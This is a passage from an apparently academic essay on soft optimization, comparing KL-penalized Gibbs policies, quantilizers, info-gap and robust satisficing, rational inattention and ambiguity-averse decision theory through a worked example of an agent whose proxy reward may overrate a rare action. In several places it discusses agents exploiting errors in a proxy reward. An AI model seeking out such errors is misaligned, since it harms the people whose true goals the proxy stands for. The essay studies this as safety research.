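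Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on settings of this kind, and that the reward model is still a proxy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) at least gives τ a meaning, since a strong penalty corresponds to a modest update and a very weak penalty corresponds to treating the reward as absolute truth. The paper expresses doubt that the equivalence is exact when engineers rely on early stopping instead of an explicit penalty.

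*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) proves that a loss-based posterior is an ordinary Bayesian belief only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. Otherwise it is what the paper calls a "decision posterior", which rests on preferences. A reward model's score is not usually the log-likelihood of any observed data. The standard arguments for Bayesian updating therefore don't show that an agent should follow the Gibbs policy.

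### Belief, action and feedback

Tempering spreads belief, but an agent can still maximize expected value under that belief, so tempering can make it more cautious without making it randomize. Suppose again that D is worth 5 with probability p and −20 otherwise, and C is worth 2, so D is better when p is above 0.88. The agent starts with p at 0.5 and sees evidence that is 19 times as likely if D is good. Ordinary updating raises p to 0.95, and the agent chooses D. At η = 0.5, the evidence multiplies the odds by only √19, or about 4.4, so p rises to only 0.81 and the agent chooses C every time.

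Tempering can also make an agent less cautious. If p starts at 0.95 and the evidence is ten times as likely if D is bad as if it is good, ordinary updating lowers p to 0.66 and the agent chooses C. At η = 0.25, p is still 0.91 and the agent chooses D. A small η keeps the agent near its prior, as a KL penalty keeps it near π0, and either can do harm if that starting point is bad.

A statistician can discover that η is wrong by checking each prediction against the next data point, and SafeBayes depends on this check. An agent that sees only U has no such test for τ. The expected proxy score rises as τ falls, whatever D is really worth, so using that score to tune τ always leads towards maximization. Tuning τ properly requires measuring V.

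### Evidence against tempering

Sometimes a model predicts better with η above 1. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) reports that ResNet-20, an image-recognition network, classified a standard set of small photographs significantly better when the researchers sharpened its posterior by raising it to the power 1/T, with T well below 1. They called this improvement the *cold-posterior effect*. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) explains that sharpening the posterior also sharpens the prior, while tempering changes only the likelihood. With a uniform prior the two are the same, and T = 0.1 would make 100 coin flips count as 1,000.

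Later researchers disagreed about how general the effect is. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) found that cold posteriors were unnecessary and sometimes harmful, and attributed the effect largely to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with any one of the three factors in its title. Curation can justify a larger η. If curators kept only images with clear labels, each label is more reliable than the model assumes and should count for more. A statistician who knows only that a model is wrong therefore can't tell whether to raise or lower η. Similarly, if a proxy ranks actions correctly but understates the differences between them, designers should optimize it harder.

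In large samples the choice of η may hardly matter. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves that tempering has no meaningful effect on predictions in moderate-to-large samples, and that the search for the best-predicting η then becomes ill-defined. If a coin lands heads 9,000 times in 10,000 flips, the predicted chance of heads is 0.900 at η = 1 and 0.899 at η = 0.1. This is compatible with the regression results, because the posterior there had not yet settled on one model. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) give conditions under which the posterior mean is asymptotically normal even if the statistician chose η from the data, but they say that how to choose η in practice is still an open question.

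Log-likelihoods add up as observations arrive, so the data eventually outweigh the prior at any fixed η. A proxy score on a fixed scale doesn't accumulate in this way, so this reassurance doesn't extend to τ.

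## Robust satisficing and info-gap decision theory

Designers who can't say how likely their proxy is to fail may still know what result they need. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word *satisficing*, from "satisfy" and "suffice", for taking an option that meets a set requirement instead of looking for the best one. One reason to satisfice is that finding the best option may take more effort than it is worth. Another is that the goal may be bounded, as when a student only needs to pass an exam. The third reason, and the only one of these that concerns doubt about the proxy, is that a modest requirement leaves room for error. An option that scores 2 on the proxy can be overrated by 1.5 and still deliver 0.5.

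### Choosing the option that tolerates the most error

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim built *info-gap decision theory* on this idea, and Sniedovich (2007) describes it in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*. The agent starts with a best estimate of whatever is uncertain. Around this estimate are nested sets of possible true values, indexed by a number h. The set at h = 0 contains only the estimate, and the sets expand as h grows. Nobody has to specify how large h might be or how likely any value is. The designers also set a required outcome, T. The *robustness* of an option is the largest h at which the option meets this requirement for every value in the set, and the agent chooses the most robust option.

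In the four-action example, suppose the proxy scores are the estimate and each true value lies within h/π0(a) of its score. Rare actions get wider margins, as they did under Taylor's limit on average hidden loss, where k played the role of h. Action a is guaranteed to meet the requirement as long as U(a) − h/π0(a) is at least T. Its robustness is the largest h that satisfies this condition, which is π0(a)·(U(a) − T).

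| Requirement T | B | C | D | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.135 | 0.045 | B |
| 1.5 | fails | 0.045 | 0.035 | C |
| 1.8 | fails | 0.018 | 0.032 | D |
| 3 | fails | fails | 0.020 | D |

The agent switches from B to C at a requirement of about 0.57 and from C to D at about 1.63. As the designers demand more, the agent moves further toward rare actions and can tolerate less error. If they demand 5, only D meets the requirement, and it has no margin for error.

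The agent never needs to randomize here. At the largest h for which the most robust action still meets the requirement T, no action has a worst case above T. Because each action's error is bounded separately, the worst case of a mixture is the weighted average of its actions' worst cases, so it can't exceed T either.

This changes if the errors share one budget, as the hidden losses do in Taylor's theorem. A policy's robustness is then its expected proxy minus T, divided by the largest ratio of its probability for an action to π0's. The most robust policy is the quantilizer that keeps every action scoring above T. It samples from π0 until it draws such an action, which is very close to satisficing in Simon's original sense. At T = 0.5 this policy has a robustness of 0.33, compared with 0.15 for B alone.

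Either way, the caution comes from the link between error and π0. If every action had the same margin h, robustness would be U(a) − T, and the agent would choose D whatever the requirement T, because equal doubt about every score leaves the ranking unchanged, as with shrinkage.

### The case for robust satisficing as a standard of rationality

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, argue that robust satisficing is the right standard whenever people can't attach meaningful probabilities to outcomes. Their main example is a student choosing among half a dozen colleges. The usual advice is to score each college on everything that matters, weight the scores and add them up. But the scores are guesses, the student's priorities may change, and nobody can predict whether the student will get along with a roommate, so any probabilities the student assigned would mean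 little.

The student can instead ask which college would still be satisfactory if the guesses were badly wrong. For a student who wants to study field biology, a college with three field biologists is more robust than a college with one, because it can lose a professor and still teach the subject.

Simon defended satisficing as a concession to limited minds, and an ideal reasoner would not need it. Schwartz and colleagues argue from limits of information that no amount of computing can overcome, so their argument applies to ideal reasoners too. They add that robust satisficing may be right even when probabilities are available, if several options look about equally good, because such options can still differ greatly in how well they hold up when things go wrong.

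A critic could say that an agent should include robustness in its utility function and maximize that. Schwartz and colleagues reply that the enlarged utility function would also rest on estimates that may be wrong, so the agent should satisfice it as well. They argue that this doesn't lead to an infinite regress if the agent is willing at some point to judge what it knows and what it doesn't.

That judgement may bring probabilities back in. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) discusses whether robust satisficing seems plausible only because people implicitly assume probabilities that the theory is meant to avoid. In the college example, for instance, three biologists seem safer than one because three departures seem less likely than one. But if all three depend on a grant that is about to end, counting them is misleading.

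Ben-Haim (2010) treats the connection with probability as a point in the theory's favour, citing theorems that give conditions under which the most robust option is also the most likely to meet the requirement. In the four-action example, one sufficient condition is that the errors, multiplied by π0(a), follow the same distribution for every action. Designers can rely on such a result without knowing the distribution, but they need to believe that the condition holds.

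One special case requires no such belief. Suppose C is certainly worth 2 and D's value is unknown. C is sure to meet any requirement of 2 or less and sure to fail any higher one, in which case D is at least as likely to succeed. But the option more likely to succeed can have the lower expected value. With a requirement of 3, the agent would choose D even if D had a 1% chance of being worth 5 and a 99% chance of being worth −20.

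### Sniedovich's objections

Sniedovich proves that info-gap theory is a special case of maximin, although Ben-Haim's book presents it as "radically different" from all other theories of decision under uncertainty. In the maximin problem, the agent chooses an option and a value of h, and an opponent then chooses the true value from the set of size h. The agent's payoff is h if the option meets the requirement and zero otherwise. The agent gets the highest worst-case payoff by choosing the most robust option and setting h equal to that option's robustness.

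Ben-Haim concedes that maximin can always describe a robust satisficer's choice, given a suitable belief about the size of the errors. The reply is that real agents can't adjust their beliefs to fit their choices, and that the two rules can lead to different choices even when the beliefs are the same. Suppose the designers think h could be as large as 0.1, and they require at least 1.8. Neither C nor D can guarantee that much. Maximin selects C, whose worst case is 0.89. Info-gap selects D because it meets the requirement up to a larger h, although its worst case at h = 0.1 is −5.

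Ben-Haim offers such disagreements as a reason to prefer robust satisficing. When the proxy is doubtful, they look more like a reason against it, because the rule ignores how bad the outcome is when an option misses the requirement.

Sniedovich also objects that the analysis is local. The agent's choice depends only on the sets up to the size at which the most robust option fails, so enlarging the full range of possibilities a thousandfold would not change it. In an example from Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009), info-gap ranks highest an option that meets the requirement near the estimate but fails over most of the range. The alternative meets the requirement over most of the range but fails somewhere near the estimate.

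This matters if the estimate is poor, which is the situation the theory is meant for. Sniedovich's 2007 article considers an investor who divides money between two assets and requires a return of 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put 60% into the first asset. If they are 10 and 20, it is to put everything into the second. The four-action example is just as sensitive at T = 0.5, where raising C's score from 2 to 2.2 moves the agent from B to C. Sniedovich concludes that the uncertainty isn't severe if the estimate is good, and that the agent has no reason to study the estimate's neighbourhood if it is bad.

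The dispute continued in *Risk Analysis*, where Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, called this use of local robustness incautious. In the same issue, Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, answered that the amount of error a decision can tolerate is worth knowing in exactly those cases where nobody knows the largest possible error. The analyst has to judge whether the robustness is small, which justifies confidence only near the estimate, or large, which justifies confidence much further from it.

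This is a fair reason to calculate robustness, but a weaker reason to choose by it. At T = 0.5, B's robustness of 0.15 means that its score could be 0.5 too high without harm. That is reassuring only if a larger error is implausible for an action that people take 30% of the time. So the designers still need to judge how large the errors might be, although they can do this after seeing how much error each option tolerates.

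### Where the requirement comes from

Sometimes the requirement comes from outside. In Ben-Haim's examples, a regulator may demand a failure rate below one in a million per year, and a stockbroker who talks of maximizing clients' wealth needs only to beat other brokers. Ben-Haim argues that the choice between a familiar technology and a promising but uncertain one should depend on such needs, which means keeping the familiar technology if it is good enough and switching if it clearly isn't.

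Many proxies come with no such requirement. T is then a free parameter like q or τ, and the designers can get B, C or D depending on the value they choose. One natural minimum is the value of existing behaviour, which is 0.53 under the proxy. At that level B is still the most robust action, but only by a small margin. T does have the advantage of being stated in terms of results, so people can debate it without knowing anything about divergences.

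How the designers set the requirement T also determines whether new options can distort the choice, as they do under minimax regret. Suppose the agent discovers an action E with a score of 10 and a base probability of 0.001. If T is fixed at 1.5, E has a robustness of only 0.0085, and the agent still chooses C. But if the designers set T to 30% of the highest available score, discovering E raises T from 1.5 to 3, and the agent switches from C to D, even though it doesn't choose E.

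### Limiting how fast results get worse

Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, developed a related method that also takes account of what happens beyond the point where a decision misses its target. Let P̂ be the distribution of outcomes estimated from data and T the target. For every distribution P, the decision must satisfy

expected reward under P ≥ T − k·d(P, P̂)

Here d measures the distance between two distributions, often as the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The number k is the decision's *fragility*, and the agent chooses the decision with the smallest k.

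Distributionally robust optimization guarantees nothing outside its fixed uncertainty set, and info-gap guarantees the full requirement only up to some horizon of uncertainty h. Long, Sim and Zhou's condition allows a shortfall as soon as the distribution P differs from the estimate, but limits how fast the shortfall can grow with the distance between them, however large that distance is.

In the four-action example, with h as the distance, an action's worst case falls by 1/π0(a) for each unit of h. Any action that scores at least T therefore has a fragility of 1/π0(a), which is 3.3 for B, 11.1 for C and 100 for D. At T = 1.8, the agent prefers C to D, whereas under info-gap it chose D.

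It can do even better by randomizing. Choosing B 20% of the time and C 80% gives an expected proxy score of exactly 1.8 and a fragility of 9.6. This works because the target applies to the average, and C alone exceeds it. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) proves a similar result for a monopolist who is unsure what buyers will pay. At the optimum, the seller's fragility-adjusted revenue exactly equals the target.

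### Evidence from simulations and machine learning

Long, Sim and Zhou tested their method on investment portfolios and on a problem of stocking goods across a network. They report that it improved performance on new data by several measures, and so reduced the optimizer's curse.

Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, analyse a version of robust satisficing in which the decision maker accepts an estimated loss up to a fraction ε above the lowest achievable. If ε is 10%, their bound allows the true loss to stay 10% above the optimum however much data arrives, so they recommend reducing ε as the sample grows. If the decision will apply to a different population from the one in the data, the bound gains a term proportional to the distance between the two, and more data does not shrink that term.

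Their experiments used simulated linear regression. With ten variables and few observations, robust satisficing predicted better than ordinary fitting, and larger tolerances did best. The advantage faded as the sample grew. When the true relationship shifted after training, robust satisficing almost always did better than ordinary fitting if the shift was large, and about as well or slightly worse if it was small.

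They also compared robust satisficing with distributionally robust optimization. For this kind of problem, each tolerance ε corresponds to some radius of the uncertainty set, so the two methods can produce the same solutions, and their lowest errors were similar. But robust satisficing was less sensitive to the choice of parameter. Within 15% of the best setting, its mean squared error stayed around 0.125, while that of distributionally robust optimization rose as high as 0.30.

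Researchers have also applied the criterion to sequential decisions. According to Li and colleagues, Ruan and colleagues (2023) extended it to Markov decision processes, and their method outperformed the usual worst-case approach in experiments. Saday and colleagues (2023) used it in Bayesian optimization, a method for finding good options with few trials, and proved a bound on its regret. *Iterative Robust Satisficing* (2026) trains neural networks to reach a target on familiar data while minimizing how fast performance deteriorates as the data change. Its tests include image collections in which some classes are rare and data in which a misleading cue stops working.

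The regression and neural-network studies take the loss function as given and treat only the data as uncertain. Applying the method to an uncertain proxy requires a distance between reward functions, such as h in the four-action example. The designers would have to choose that distance themselves, and their choice would determine which actions count as fragile.

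## Costs of deciding and doubt about the proxy as rival reasons for the KL penalty

The effort of finding the best option is one reason for satisficing, and it can also justify the KL penalty. Suppose an agent's utility function is exactly right, but every departure from its usual behaviour takes time or energy. If this effort is proportional to the KL divergence from that behaviour, the agent's best policy is the Gibbs policy, even though it has no doubt about its goal. This justification comes from the study of *bounded rationality*, or decision-making with limited resources.

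### A price on changing behaviour

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, model a decision as a change from the probabilities an agent would act on without thinking to the ones it acts on after thinking. They assume that the cost of making an event certain depends only on its probability and is higher for rarer events, and that the cost of narrowing the possibilities in two steps is the sum of the costs of the steps. If f(p) is the cost for an event of probability p, then f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). The only decreasing functions with this property are −τ·log p for some τ > 0. They compare this to a gas molecule in a box, where the work needed to push the molecule into a fraction p of the volume is proportional to −log p.

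In the four-action example, making D certain costs 4.61τ and making A certain costs 0.51τ. A partial change from π0 to π costs τ times the average of log(π/π0) under π, which is τ·KL(π‖π0). Subtracting this cost from expected utility gives the KL-penalized objective. The assumptions imply that the cost is logarithmic but don't determine τ, the conversion rate from information to effort.

This measure of cost differs from search time. If D were ten times rarer, an agent drawing from π0 until it found D would need 1,000 draws on average instead of 100, but the cost in the formula would rise only from 4.61τ to 6.91τ. Ortega and Braun leave the relationship to computing time and memory for future work. They do give an example in which an agent draws numbered balls from an urn at a price of 0.02 per draw and keeps the highest number. It should stop after about 35 draws. They also prove that, as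 the number of draws N grows, the best of N draws and the Gibbs policy with τ = 1/N become nearly identical, but this is because both choose the top option. With fewer draws, the two rules can differ a lot. The best of 54 draws from π0 is D 42% of the time, as under the Gibbs policy at τ = 1, but it is C 58% of the time, compared with 19% under the Gibbs policy.

Another difficulty is that calculating the ideal compromise between utility and effort is harder than maximizing utility. Ortega and Braun reply that the agent doesn't reason about effort but searches at random until its resources run out, and only seems to an observer to be optimizing the penalized objective. Limited computation may explain why some agents behave softly, but it doesn't explain why engineers would deliberately add a KL penalty to an agent that could easily maximize. Once the four scores are known, finding the highest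 takes three comparisons, and calculating the Gibbs policy takes more work.

### A price on information

In economics, the corresponding theory is *rational inattention*. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) assumes that a person's actions can depend on observations only through a channel of limited capacity. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay) replaces the fixed capacity with a penalty of λ per unit of information. The agent doesn't know what each action is worth, and it chooses what to learn and how much.

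They measure information by the average KL divergence between the agent's choice probabilities in each state of the world and its overall choice probabilities. If the overall probabilities are held fixed, the agent faces the KL-penalized objective separately in each state, with τ = λ, and the Gibbs policy solves it. If the actions all look alike before the agent gathers information, the overall probabilities are equal and the result is the *logit* rule, a standard model of consumer choice.

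The agent also chooses the overall probabilities, so its base distribution is not fixed. Suppose C is worth 2, and D is equally likely to be worth 5 or −5.

| Price of information λ | Overall chance of choosing D | Chance if D is worth 5 | Chance if D is worth −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.95 | <0.01 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Above a price of about 5.6, the agent always chooses C and learns nothing. If it knew all the values beforehand, it would have nothing to learn and would always take the best action, whatever the price.

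The cost accounts and the doubt account give different meanings to the same terms:

| Account | What the penalty represents | Base distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ortega and Braun | Effort of changing behaviour | What the agent would do without thinking |
| Sims | Limited capacity, with τ as its implied price | How often the agent takes each action overall |
| Matějka and McKay | Price of learning what actions are worth | The same, chosen by the agent |
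| Doubt about the proxy | Possible errors in the score | Behaviour the designers trust |

An agent that chooses A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.17, 0.23, 0.19 and 0.42 may have a perfect utility function but limited computing power for making decisions. Or it may have unlimited computing power and a penalty that its designers added because they distrust the proxy reward. We can't tell which from the probabilities alone.

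### Ortega and Lee's imaginary adversary

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, connect the two accounts mathematically by showing that the bounded agent's objective is equivalent to a game. The agent picks a policy, and an imaginary adversary then subtracts an amount C(a) from the utility of each action and incurs a penalty equal to the average of exp(C/τ) under π0.

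The adversary's best reply is C(a) = τ·log(τ·π(a)/π0(a)). This differs only by a constant from the adversary's best alteration in the duality between KL penalties and robustness to altered rewards, so the Gibbs policy is the agent's solution to both games.

A policy's worst-case guarantee holds whatever the agent's reason for adopting it, so an agent that runs out of time is as well protected as a cautious one with the same policy. This is weaker than Ortega and Lee's conclusion that agents that randomize are expressing their limited information by protecting themselves from bad outcomes, because limited time is not a belief about errors in the reward. Ortega and Lee themselves point out that for any policy someone can construct an objective that it optimizes.

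*Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) finds the same ambiguity in a broader class of models, in which people maximize expected utility minus a convex function of their choice probabilities. The function can represent the effort of avoiding mistakes, or the caution of a person who is unsure of their own utility and randomizes to guard against a hostile Nature.

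### Cheaper computation, higher stakes and better evidence

Suppose the cost of computation halves and nothing else changes. On the cost account, τ falls from 1 to 0.5, and the agent chooses D 97% of the time instead of 42%. If the utility function is right, this is an improvement because the expected score rises from 2.68 to 4.88. But if D is really worth −5, the expected true value falls from −1.48 to −4.78. On the doubt account, τ should stay at 1 because the proxy is no better than before.

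The change in search effort can be modest. An agent that produces the Gibbs policy by rejection sampling from π0 needs about 42 draws per decision at τ = 1 and 97 at τ = 0.5.

The accounts also differ when the stakes rise. If a decision affects twice as many people, all the scores may double. Matějka and McKay note that doubling every payoff is equivalent to halving the cost of information, so an agent that economizes on thought would again move to 97%. On the doubt account, the possible errors double along with the scores, so τ should double too, leaving the policy unchanged.

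If designers check many decisions and find smaller errors in the proxy than they feared, they can lower τ on the doubt account but not on the cost account, because thinking takes as much computation as before. Computation can sometimes supply such evidence, for instance by simulating what D would do. In that case, τ should fall because of what the simulation showed, by an amount that depends on how much the designers trust it.

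As λ falls and thinking gets easier, Matějka and McKay's agent becomes less likely to choose a bad D, because it uses thinking to learn actions' true values. Lowering λ from 2 to 1 cuts its chance of choosing D when D is worth −5 from 2% to under 0.1%. An agent that can compute only U isn't protected in this way, because more computation just helps it find the action with the highest score more reliably, whether or not the score is right.

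### Habits and trusted behaviour

If the KL penalty represents the effort of deciding, the base distribution is whatever the agent can do without effort, and it shifts as the agent's habits change. If the agent follows the Gibbs policy at τ = 1 until that policy becomes its new habit, it can then deliberate again at the same τ. As with periodic resets of the reference policy in training, the second round has the same effect as halving τ, so the agent now chooses D 97% of the time. After a third round it chooses D 99.9% of the time, so it approaches maximization even though deliberating has not become any easier.

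On the doubt account, repetition is not a reason to change the base policy π0. The agent's having chosen D 42% of the time is not evidence about D's safety unless someone observed the results. If the results were good, the designers could add the new behaviour to the base. Easy behaviour can also be harmful, as when a driver habitually speeds. An agent trying to save effort in deciding has good reason to stay near such a habit, but a cautious designer should choose a different base.

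### Inferring goals from choices

An observer who knows π0 can compute log(π(a)/π0(a)) for each action, which equals U(a)/τ minus a constant. At τ = 1, these log-ratios differ by the same amounts as the scores 0, 1, 2 and 5. But scores of 0, 2, 4 and 10 with τ = 2 would produce the same choice probabilities, so the observer can't separate the strength of the agent's preferences from its softness.

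Ignoring the base distribution causes a worse error. An observer who assumes a uniform base at τ = 1 would infer scores of 0, 0.31, 0.10 and 0.91 and wrongly conclude that the agent prefers B to C.

The two accounts also differ on what would happen if the agent had more time. On the cost account, A and B are mostly mistakes and the agent would nearly always choose D, whereas on the doubt account more time should make no difference. An observer who infers U has found the agent's goal on the cost account, but only the proxy on the doubt account. In the latter case, a second agent built to maximize U would lack the designers' precaution.

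### Experiments on attention and decision time

Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, tested the cost account with 30 people who solved visual puzzles online. Each puzzle had eight possible answers, one of them correct. After 90 practice trials of ten seconds each, participants did 285 trials lasting 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing in advance how long they had. With less time, their choices moved back towards the answers they gave most often overall. The inferred 1/τ rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time available.

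A Gibbs policy with a base distribution fitted the choices with an average error of 0.035 bits, compared with 0.050 bits for the same formula without one. Ortega and Stocker estimated the base from the choices they were fitting, so the lower error reflects a good description of the data more than a successful prediction. Every puzzle had a definite solution, so doubt about the goal is unlikely to explain the results.

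*Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) reports a similar pull towards habit in 200 people who learned which of three keys to press for each of three images. Participants favoured keys they often pressed for other images, and time pressure strengthened this tendency. Learning models with no penalty on complex behaviour could not explain the pattern.

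The exact KL cost does less well. In one experiment in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018), 52 people judged whether 49 or 51 of 100 balls on a screen were red. They had no time limit and could have counted. A correct answer raised their chance of winning $40 by between 5 and 95 percentage points, and each person made 50 judgements at each of four reward levels.

Average accuracy rose only from 67% to 75% as the reward increased 19-fold. With a constant price of information, the log-odds of a correct answer should be proportional to the reward, so someone who was right 67% of the time at the lowest reward should almost never err at the highest. Averages can mislead because people differ, but the individual data show the same pattern. In 221 comparisons between reward levels, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the theory predicts in 66 and significantly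 faster in 8. The results are also evidence against a fixed capacity, under which accuracy should not have risen at all.

Still, 81% of the participants showed no significant violation of a more general theory that people weigh the benefits of attention against some cost. Another Dean and Neligh experiment, with 28 people, supports active attention more directly. Participants chose between a sure 50 points and a gamble that paid slightly more in one state and less in the other. Adding a third option, worth 100 points or nothing, raised the share who took the gamble in its good state from 28% to 56%, apparently because it made finding out the state worthwhile. A Gibbs policy with fixed base weights can't produce this result, because under such a policy adding an option always lowers the probability of the others.

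These experiments provide little evidence about the doubt account, because none of them gave people a score they had reason to distrust. Fudenberg and colleagues cite other experiments in which people seem to randomize deliberately, which limited attention alone does not easily explain. That behavior is consistent with a wish to hedge, but it doesn't show that people hedge because they doubt their own utility. Evidence about how people choose also wouldn't settle how designers should build an agent.

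### Which reason can support a claim of safety

A safety claim must bound how much true value an agent could lose if its proxy is wrong. The cost account assumes that the utility function is right, so it cannot provide that bound. The softness it recommends also decreases as computation requires fewer resources, just as the agent gets better at finding actions that exploit errors in the proxy. Halving τ from 1 to 0.5 also halves the largest overrating of D that the KL penalty's guarantee covers, from 4.61 to 2.30.

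The doubt account can support a claim of safety because its premises concern the proxy's errors and the behaviour under π0. The claim is only as strong as the evidence for those premises, and good training results with a chosen τ don't provide that evidence. A limit on computing power can also be a precaution, but then the reason for it is doubt about the proxy, and someone has to keep enforcing the limit when computation becomes cheap.

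Both reasons can apply to one agent. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) combines limits on processing with doubt about how the world works in a single planning method. A similar combination can arise by accident when designers test a penalized agent that is also short of computing power. If both penalties use the same base distribution, their strengths add up. Suppose the designers' penalty contributes 0.5 and the limit on computing power another 0.5. In tests, the agent behaves as if τ were 1 and chooses D 42% of the time. Once computing power is plentiful, only the designers' 0.5 remains, and the agent chooses D 97% of the time.

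## Whether soft optimization is a principled rule or a stopgap

If doubt about the proxy is the reason for optimizing softly, softness could be either a principled rule or a stopgap. On the first view, designers sometimes know too little to assign a single probability to each way the proxy might fail, and an agent in that position can prefer a soft policy while satisfying a defensible set of axioms. On the second view, softness only compensates for poor beliefs, so designers should improve those beliefs and then let the agent maximize.

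### Axioms for choice under ambiguity

The case for the first view starts with a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and a winning bet on its color pays $100.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
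| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

*Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reports that most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. The choices violate the *sure-thing principle*, one of the axioms from which Leonard Savage derived expected utility. It says that an outcome two bets share should not affect which of them is better. The two pairs of bets differ only in the payoff for yellow, which is the same for both bets within each pair, so someone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

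Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, replace this requirement with weaker ones. Four of their axioms are standard: the agent can rank all options consistently, small changes in probability don't cause jumps in the ranking, an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and the agent is not indifferent to everything. The other two are distinctive:

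- *Certainty-independence*: mixing two options with the same sure outcome never changes their order. The classical axiom says this of mixing with any option, which ignores the possibility that the third option hedges one of the two.
- *Uncertainty aversion*: if the agent is indifferent between two options, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.

They prove that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it has a set of priors and ranks each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. In Ellsberg's case, such an agent ranks the bets by the last column of the table.

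*Variational preferences* are more general. An agent with these preferences ranks an option f by the minimum, over all priors p, of

E_p[u(f)] + c(p)

where c(p) is higher for priors that the agent finds less plausible. Designers can therefore treat a hypothesis as far-fetched without excluding it. According to Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, both maximin over a set of priors and the multiplier criterion are special cases.

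Both theories give up the sure-thing principle. Maximin over priors keeps another of Savage's axioms, *weak comparative probability*, which requires that the size of the prize not affect which event an agent prefers to bet on. Variational preferences can violate this axiom too. Suppose one event has a known probability of 40%, and another has an estimated probability of 50%, with c(p) = 10·(p − 0.5)². The agent prefers the uncertain bet when the prize is 1 (0.475 versus 0.40) but the known bet when the prize is 5 (2 versus 1.875).

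The quantilizer fits Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem if the set of priors contains every distribution over hidden losses that satisfies Taylor's limit. The KL-penalized objective has the same form, because J(π) is the policy's lowest expected true value over the set of rewards that the penalty guards against. So an agent can optimize softly and still be coherent. But the axioms imply only that some set of priors exists. They don't involve the base distribution π0 or give designers a reason to choose one set over another.

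### The same choices from a single prior

A theorem that Abraham Wald proved in 1947 weakens the claim that soft agents need a special theory. If there are finitely many hypotheses about V, any policy π that no other policy dominates maximizes expected value under some prior. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its expected values under the hypotheses, and these points form a convex set because the agent can randomize. Since no policy dominates π, its point lies on the boundary of the set, and a hyperplane touches the set there with the whole set on one side. The hyperplane gives each hypothesis a non-negative weight, and scaling these weights to add up to one produces the prior.

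*Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) concludes that someone who follows Wald's approach always chooses as if maximizing expected utility, even when using a minimax rule.

The four-action example shows what this prior looks like. With k = 0.1, the best policy was the quantilizer with q = 0.1, which guarantees 1.30. Suppose an agent assigns 63% probability to the whole hidden loss being on C, where it would be 1.11, and 37% to it being on D, where it would be 10. The expected losses are then 0.7 on C and 3.7 on D, so both actions are worth 1.30, while B is worth only 1. This is the *least favourable prior*, the one under which the highest expected value the agent can achieve is as low as possible.

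Under this prior the quantilizer is optimal, but no better than always choosing C, always choosing D or any mixture of the two. If the probability of a loss on D is 36%, the agent should always choose D, and if the probability is 38%, the agent should always choose C.

Critics of soft optimization can therefore argue that an agent has no need to randomize if its designers believe the least favourable prior, because it can maximize expected value under that prior. If the designers don't believe it, critics can ask why they should act as though they did.

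The reply is that the designers don't need to believe the least favourable prior, because the quantilizer's guarantee holds for any hidden loss within the limit. The prior is also a by-product of the calculation. If D's score rises from 5 to 8, the prior probability of a loss on D rises from 37% to 64%, whatever the evidence about D. This reply succeeds if the designers can't narrow down where the loss is, but if they can, they are ignoring information.

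Wald's result also applies only to complete plans that the agent chooses in advance. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020) give a financial example in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*. An investor who dislikes ambiguity may refuse to trade an asset over a wide range of known prices, which no expected utility maximizer would do. But if the investor places limit orders, which fix in advance what to do at each price, their behaviour is indistinguishable from expected utility maximization.

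### Why obey the coin?

Howard Raiffa used randomization to argue against Ellsberg's choices. In the version that Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) use in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, a bet on white wins with a known probability of 49%. A second urn contains green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. Someone who flips a fair coin and bets on green if it lands heads and yellow if tails wins with probability 50% whatever the urn contains, so betting on white is a mistake.

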